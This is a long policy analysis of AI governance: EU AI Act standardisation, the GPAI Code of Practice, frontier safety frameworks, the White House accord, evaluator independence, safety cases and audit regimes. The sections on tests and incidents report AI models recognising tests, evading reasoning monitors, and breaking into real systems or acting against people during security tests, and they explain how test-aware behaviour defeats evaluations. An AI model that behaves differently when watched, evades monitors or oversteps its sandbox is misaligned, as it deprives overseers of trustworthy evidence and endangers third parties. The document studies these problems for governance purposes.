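In its reply of February 2026, the Commission said it had no official statistics on whom JTC 21's experts represented, but it cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of them. CEN and CENELEC's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The questionnaire is some evidence against the charge that companies hold most of the seats, but the result depends on how the experts described themselves, and outsiders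 cannot check those descriptions without a list of clients. If 55 of 100 experts belonged to these groups but 15 of them were consultants with corporate clients, 60 of the 100 would be working for companies.

Drafting takes years of meetings, which large companies can pay people to attend, so a count of seats would not show how much influence they have. The EU also funds other interests, giving about €4.2 million a year in total to four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, though this covers standards of every kind. Small Business Standards, one of the four, chairs the working group that developed EN 18286, and the consumer body ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed from the beginning. The environmental group ECOS seems only to monitor the AI work. The Commission accepts that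 long procedures and the cost of taking part remain obstacles for such groups.

The secrecy of draft standards is also disputed. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argues that this applies only after a standard is cited, because a draft has no legal effect. It adds that releasing drafts and minutes would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On this view, the public has no right to read a standard until it is too late to influence the text.

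The Commission's best answer to this criticism is that anyone may comment during the enquiry. But the German standards body, DIN (2026), listed the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80, and an interested group might need to study drafts in all ten areas. The shortcut of October 2025 weakens the answer further, because even if a critic finds a real fault during the enquiry, the committee can publish the standard unchanged and consider the criticism for the next version.

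The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, nevertheless asked the Commission for improvements, a request announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

The Commission's first argument for the system is that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes people who know how AI systems work, many of whom work in industry. ASME's boiler committee also needed industry experts, and the Hydrolevel case showed how an expert can use such a position against a competitor. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law and look for problems early, but they do not vote or draft, and the Commission's main power over a standard is to refuse to cite it.

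Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if no satisfactory standard arrives. These give the same presumption of conformity. But in February 2026, with the standards already ten months late, the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications and might issue guidance instead. This fallback therefore puts little pressure on the committee, although the Commission said it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its review.

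The benefit to small firms is a stronger argument. The hiring company with 40 employees cannot easily pay lawyers and statisticians to interpret every article of the Act, but a large competitor can. A standard gives both the same instructions. This helps only if the standards are short and clear enough for a small firm to use, and ten areas of requirements may still be a lot for 40 people.

### Changing or withdrawing a standard

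If a cited standard is too weak, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Withdrawal removes the presumption of conformity, though companies may still use the standard. An ordinary revision goes back through the committee, and the Commission must review and cite the new version before that version gives a presumption of conformity.

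JTC 21 was due to start on the next version of each fast-tracked standard immediately after publication. A revision that took half as long as the first version of EN 18286 would still take about 20 months, enough time for a developer that released a major new model every six months to release three. When the Commission sent its first request in May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was two months old, and OpenAI had replaced it several times before the first citation.

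The delay may matter less for EN 18286 than for some other standards, because a procedure for reporting serious incidents can stay the same when the model changes. A standard that lists attacks to test for may be out of date within months. Even if the authority knew of a new attack, a provider that passed the listed tests would keep its presumption of conformity until the authority proved that the system broke the law or the Commission changed the citation.

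### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate duties under the Act. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but no harmonised standard covers them yet. Instead, independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. They started in autumn 2024 and published the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. This took less than a quarter of the time between the first standards request and the first citation.

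By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act.

A provider can rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties if the Commission has assessed the Code as adequate. But signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, as the Digital Omnibus confirms, so authorities do not have to start by assuming that the provider complies. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance in another way, and the Commission has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information. The Code therefore attracts providers for much the same reason as a standard does, but offers a weaker legal benefit.

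The Code should also be easier to change. The AI Office can encourage a review whenever technology or new standards make one necessary, and national standards bodies don't have to vote. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to extend a code to the whole EU by approving it through a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the Code is adequate and monitors how well it works. But a signatory that dislikes a new version could presumably decline to sign it, so the AI Office needs the companies' cooperation to make the Code stricter.

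Quick drafting left some of the Code's terms open to interpretation. Commitment 8 requires providers to allocate responsibility for managing systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. It lists four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how to interpret the commitment, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries. It includes a detailed checklist that an assessor can use to confirm that a company has put someone in charge of each of the four responsibilities, though it is much harder to find out whether the company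 listens to those people.

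## Safety frameworks at the frontier AI developers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks each signatory to manage severe risks by defining measurable tiers of risk based on what its model can do. Several developers were doing something similar before the Code was written, in published policies called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, piloted the first in September 2023. California made such a document compulsory for large developers in January 2026, and Illinois will require an independent audit every year from 2028.

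### From one company's policy to state law

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic put it into practice with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit that November, the British government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later.

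METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty had not. But the number of companies with a policy had more than doubled within a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). METR compared the twelve documents and counted how many included each of nine elements.

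| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the released model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A timetable for tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out the model's full capabilities | 7 |

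The least common promise is to test models thoroughly enough to reveal their dangerous abilities, and the other promises depend on it. Testers who give a model poor tools or too little time may wrongly conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability. The developer would then see no reason to add safeguards or halt a release.

METR recorded whether a framework mentioned each element, but not how good the commitment was, and it stressed that the policies differ substantially. Still, a company writing its first framework can easily use METR's list of elements as an outline. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers many of the same elements. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets its thresholds.

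Because the law does not set the thresholds itself, cautious lawyers have a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to have an outside test every two months, and another promises tests "when appropriate". If each goes five months without a test, the first has broken its promise and may have broken the law, but an authority would struggle to show that the second had done either.

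In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way out of a dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own methods and disclose their evidence. Officials can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

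New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Act requires them to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

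### Threshold, test, safeguard, decision

In each framework, the developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests whether the model is close to having it, adds safeguards if it is, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks. A model reaches it if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI must not release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

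Suppose OpenAI tests a new model by giving 40 novices a harmless planning task of similar difficulty. Twenty may use only tools available in 2021, and two of them succeed. The other twenty may also use the model, and five succeed. The success rate is more than twice as high with the model, but a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about one time in five even if the model made no difference. The test therefore does not show whether the model crosses the threshold, and the decision depends on whether the developer treats an unclear result as a pass.

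The choice of comparison matters as much. If the first group could use a rival's chatbot that was already on sale, five of them might succeed too, and the new model would seem to add nothing. OpenAI fixes the comparison at 2021, which prevents each new model from looking harmless just because it adds little to the previous one.

If OpenAI treats the model as High, it might train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add software that blocks harmful answers. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that skilled attackers got past models' defences against prompt injection about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same, independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 per cent. The defence would then stop 93 per cent of single attempts, half of all attackers who try ten times, and only 3 per cent of those who try fifty times. Without the number of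 attempts, readers can learn little from any one of these figures about whether the risk is small enough.

Developers also draw the line in different places. These are the thresholds for weapons in four of the frameworks that METR compared.

| Developer | Whom the model must help | What it must help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it |
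| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat |
| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Microsoft | People with medium skills, or experts | A known threat for the first group, a novel one for experts |

A model that helped novices make something but not use it could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's. Two developers could therefore both truthfully report that their models were below their own thresholds, even though one model was more dangerous.

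### What the frameworks have changed

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Much of the shortfall was therefore in commitments that no developer had yet made, such as a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Because the scores rate only the written frameworks, a developer could raise its score by rewriting its framework and changing nothing else, and a careful developer that wrote little would score badly.

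Developers have both loosened and tightened their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. In February 2026 TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk, and argued that pausing while others continued would leave less careful developers in the lead.

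That argument may be right, but it applies to nearly any burdensome promise that competitors have not made. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and explain significant changes to its framework, which lets the public see when the developer weakens its commitments but does not prevent it from doing so.

The best evidence that frameworks affect releases comes from 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested a new model and could not rule out that it would help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that all three responded with tighter security, controls on use and real-time monitoring. They treated an unclear result as a reason for caution before any American law required a framework. However, they might have added the safeguards without a framework, since a disaster would have been ruinous for them. They also still released the models, with the safeguards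 in place.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, the weak point was the final decision, which a framework can describe but cannot make.

### The White House accord

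On the same day, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The accord asks developers for four layers of oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as follows.

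| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other three, receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes problems |

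The text is about a page long and creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

The second layer resembles internal audit, which companies in other industries have used for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends that internal auditors report directly to the board, so that the managers they criticise cannot suppress the findings. Internal auditors should have unrestricted access to the company's information and can work there all year, so they see more than most outsiders. The accord's board committee could provide that reporting line to the board.

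The upper three layers mostly check the first, so all four could share its blind spots, as can happen whenever everyone relies on the same method. The external auditor could find some of these blind spots by testing the model with different methods, which the accord allows but does not require.

Desai points out that the accord also does not define what qualifications an external assessor needs, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, give it a narrow scope, receive a favourable report and still keep its promise as fully as a developer that invited a hostile expert to examine everything. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and submit their work to independent review.

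The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out conditions for outside organisations that evaluate AI from inside a developer. Under these conditions, the developer should not own or govern the evaluators, give them other significant business, or make their payment depend on what they find. The evaluators should have full control over what they write. Each developer should also admit several organisations with different views, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.

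Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that its longer independence standard, AEF-1, has many gaps. He says it does not cover recent employment at a developer, past consulting work or pending job offers, and lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator who left an AI company, gave his shares to his sister, and took funding from a charity whose founder had invested in that company. The company then offers him a job during the evaluation. Few people would call him independent, even if he had signed a form declaring that he was.

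A strict rule against such ties would exclude many qualified evaluators, because few people understand these models and many of those who do have worked for a developer or soon will. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. A waiting period between jobs would exclude fewer people than a permanent ban, but it would still make evaluators harder to recruit.

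Bak-Coleman's other objection is that evaluators who want access to a developer's next model have a reason to go easy on the current one. This is harder to answer with a rule about individuals, and it applies even to governments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many advanced models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities, but it cannot compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it relies on the developers' goodwill.

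### Models that recognise a test

An independent assessor still needs tests that work. Developers publish a system card with each major model, reporting its test results. According to the card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

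A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently, but if it does, extra testing helps very little. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 2 per cent of ordinary tasks of a certain kind, but perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognised none of 500 tests, it would fail about ten, and the chance of no failures would be about one in 24,000. If it recognised 95 per cent of them, the chance of no failures would be 61 per cent, and an assessor might then report a clean result in good faith.

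Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way. Regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a published pattern of speeds. When the cars' software detected signs of a test, such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, it turned the pollution controls fully on. In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University tested two of the company's models on the road and measured nitrogen oxides at roughly 5 to 35 times the American limit.

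The laboratory test was the same everywhere so that buyers and regulators could compare cars, but this also made it easy for Volkswagen's software to recognise. A standard set of AI tests would have the same weakness, and published questions can also end up in the next model's training data. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, but a model might learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, so investigators may not find an engineer or a line of code responsible.

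Regulators addressed this problem in cars by also measuring emissions on real roads. AI developers can similarly study how people use their released models, but this works only for harms that society can tolerate discovering after release. A car's excess pollution adds up slowly over many journeys, but one person who gets a model's help with a weapon could do enormous damage.

Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

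The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar accident. It gave AI agents internet access during a cyber test because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It had resumed most of its work by 1 October. These changes make the tests safer, but restricting internet access also makes them less realistic, which might make them easier to recognise as tests. A standard that fixed the test design in July 2026 would have been out of date by October.

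### Safety cases and their templates

When tests are weak evidence, a developer can try to show that it built the model carefully. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that aircraft engineers test how an engine copes with a bird strike, but the argument for its safety also rests on design decisions made years earlier. They argue that most safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the moment of release. In these cases, developers claim that a model is safe because they found no dangerous behaviour, and say little about how they chose the training data or method.

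On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the documents must cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave well, confines it and monitors it. AI agents find and repair faulty exercises that reward cheating, and OpenAI tracks whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

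Another employee must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any of them can veto the run. The duty to dissent addresses Leveson's complaint that people who have to argue for safety stop looking for danger. The dissenting employee may still hold back, especially when a delay would be expensive. But the written record would make it harder for executives to quietly ignore a warning.

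Nobody on the Nimrod project had that job. The project also shows how a safety case can become a document that confirms what its writers already believe. Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers could repeat this "paper safety", and they find some existing examples poorly argued. One bases its claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyber attack directly on test results, without explaining why those results are enough.

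They object most clearly to a suggestion by Clymer and colleagues, whose work much of this research builds on, that regulators could turn good safety-case arguments into hard standards. A safety case is supposed to fit one system in one setting and to change when either does. AISI researchers have already published sketches and templates, including one for an "inability argument", the argument that a model is safe because it cannot carry out a certain kind of attack.

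Such a template is useful while its central claim is true. Once models can carry out the attack, the developer needs a different argument, perhaps that its safeguards will stop anyone from using that ability. If a regulator had by then written the inability template into its rules, developers would have a reason to choose tests that their models still failed. The risk comes mostly from making templates compulsory. They do help beginners see what a complete argument looks like, and they let regulators compare one developer's reasoning with another's.

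### What should come first

The AI Security Institute (AISI) wants developers to agree on best practice before anyone writes formal standards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, it offered to work with companies on the most urgent technical practices, which could later inform standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements. One example is the guidance that an international network of government AI institutes completed in 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers choosing tests, bringing out a model's full abilities and recording the settings, so that two evaluators can compare results.

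Evaluators need to publish their methods so that others can compare results, but publishing the questions could help models learn the answers and attackers learn the dangerous parts. Canada's institute recommends being open about aims and methods but keeping sensitive details secret, which means outsiders have to trust the evaluator on the details that matter most.

The argument for international agreement is that companies would otherwise face different tests in every country. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns of overlapping and confusing regimes. But developers can ignore voluntary practices, and AISI could lose access to their models if they found its advice too demanding.

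Another British plan, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), favours professional certification or registration for assessors, as described in the introduction. A competent assessor can use judgement where no good standard exists, and keep using it when the models change. But a certification exam needs a syllabus, so the profession would first have to agree on at least part of the assessment method.

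The roadmap is also a plan for economic growth. It counts 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, and predicts that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI come down. Independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market. A government that wants the industry to grow this much may find it awkward to strike off many of its firms.

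Illinois has started by requiring audits, with a deadline that gives developers a reason to hire auditors and auditors a reason to develop methods they can sell. California is regulating the auditors at the same time. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, one new California law sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and another creates a state register and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on several of them.

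An early deadline can also produce weak audits. New York City's hiring law required one calculation, and few employers paid auditors for anything more. Illinois audits may be even weaker, because much of the auditor's job will be to compare a developer's conduct with a framework that the developer wrote. If the developer committed to little in that framework, a clean audit will be weak evidence of safety.

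*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and pay them from industry fees. Developers would no longer choose their own auditors, so an auditor would not lose the next contract for reporting a fault.

The Gujarat experiment supports this idea, since random assignment and central payment were two of the changes that made auditors more honest. But the researchers also had inspectors repeat the measurements and paid accurate auditors more. Nobody can yet check an AI evaluation as easily as a chimney reading. Payment into the clearinghouse would also be optional, so the developers with most to hide could stay out unless customers or a law required it.

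The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, cautions against rushing into any of these systems. Its paper *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), co-written by Miranda Bogen, who also co-wrote *Going pro?*, warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites the city's hiring law as an example of a scope too narrow to change what employers do. A useful assessment therefore has to cover the right risks, including ordinary ones, and give the public more than a certificate for the company to advertise.

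The state laws on frontier models concentrate on catastrophes rather than ordinary risks, so an auditor could approve a developer whose model treated job applicants or tenants unfairly. The developers' own frameworks also cover different risks from one another. METR's comparison shows that Meta's covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, while Nvidia's also covered persuasion and large-scale discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology's companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that tests that measure what assessors intend are notoriously hard to build, and that there is little agreement about the main risks or how they might arise.

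One objection to waiting is that developers continue to assess their own safety until someone acts. The Federation of American Scientists writes that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they picked. This slightly overstates the case, because AISI also tests models, but only those that developers agree to share. A less obvious problem with waiting is that the people who should write the standard need to know which tests predicted real failures, and most of that evidence is inside the companies.

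A law could make that evidence available without prescribing the tests, by setting who appoints and pays the assessors, what they may see and what they must publish, while leaving the methods free to change. Singer and colleagues make a similar case for SB 53, and the AI Evaluator Forum's request for several assessors with different views would fit such a law well. Several conflicting reports are harder for a regulator to use than one grade, and they would cost developers more. But a regulator that hired only one assessor would not know if another competent assessor would have reached the opposite conclusion about the same model.
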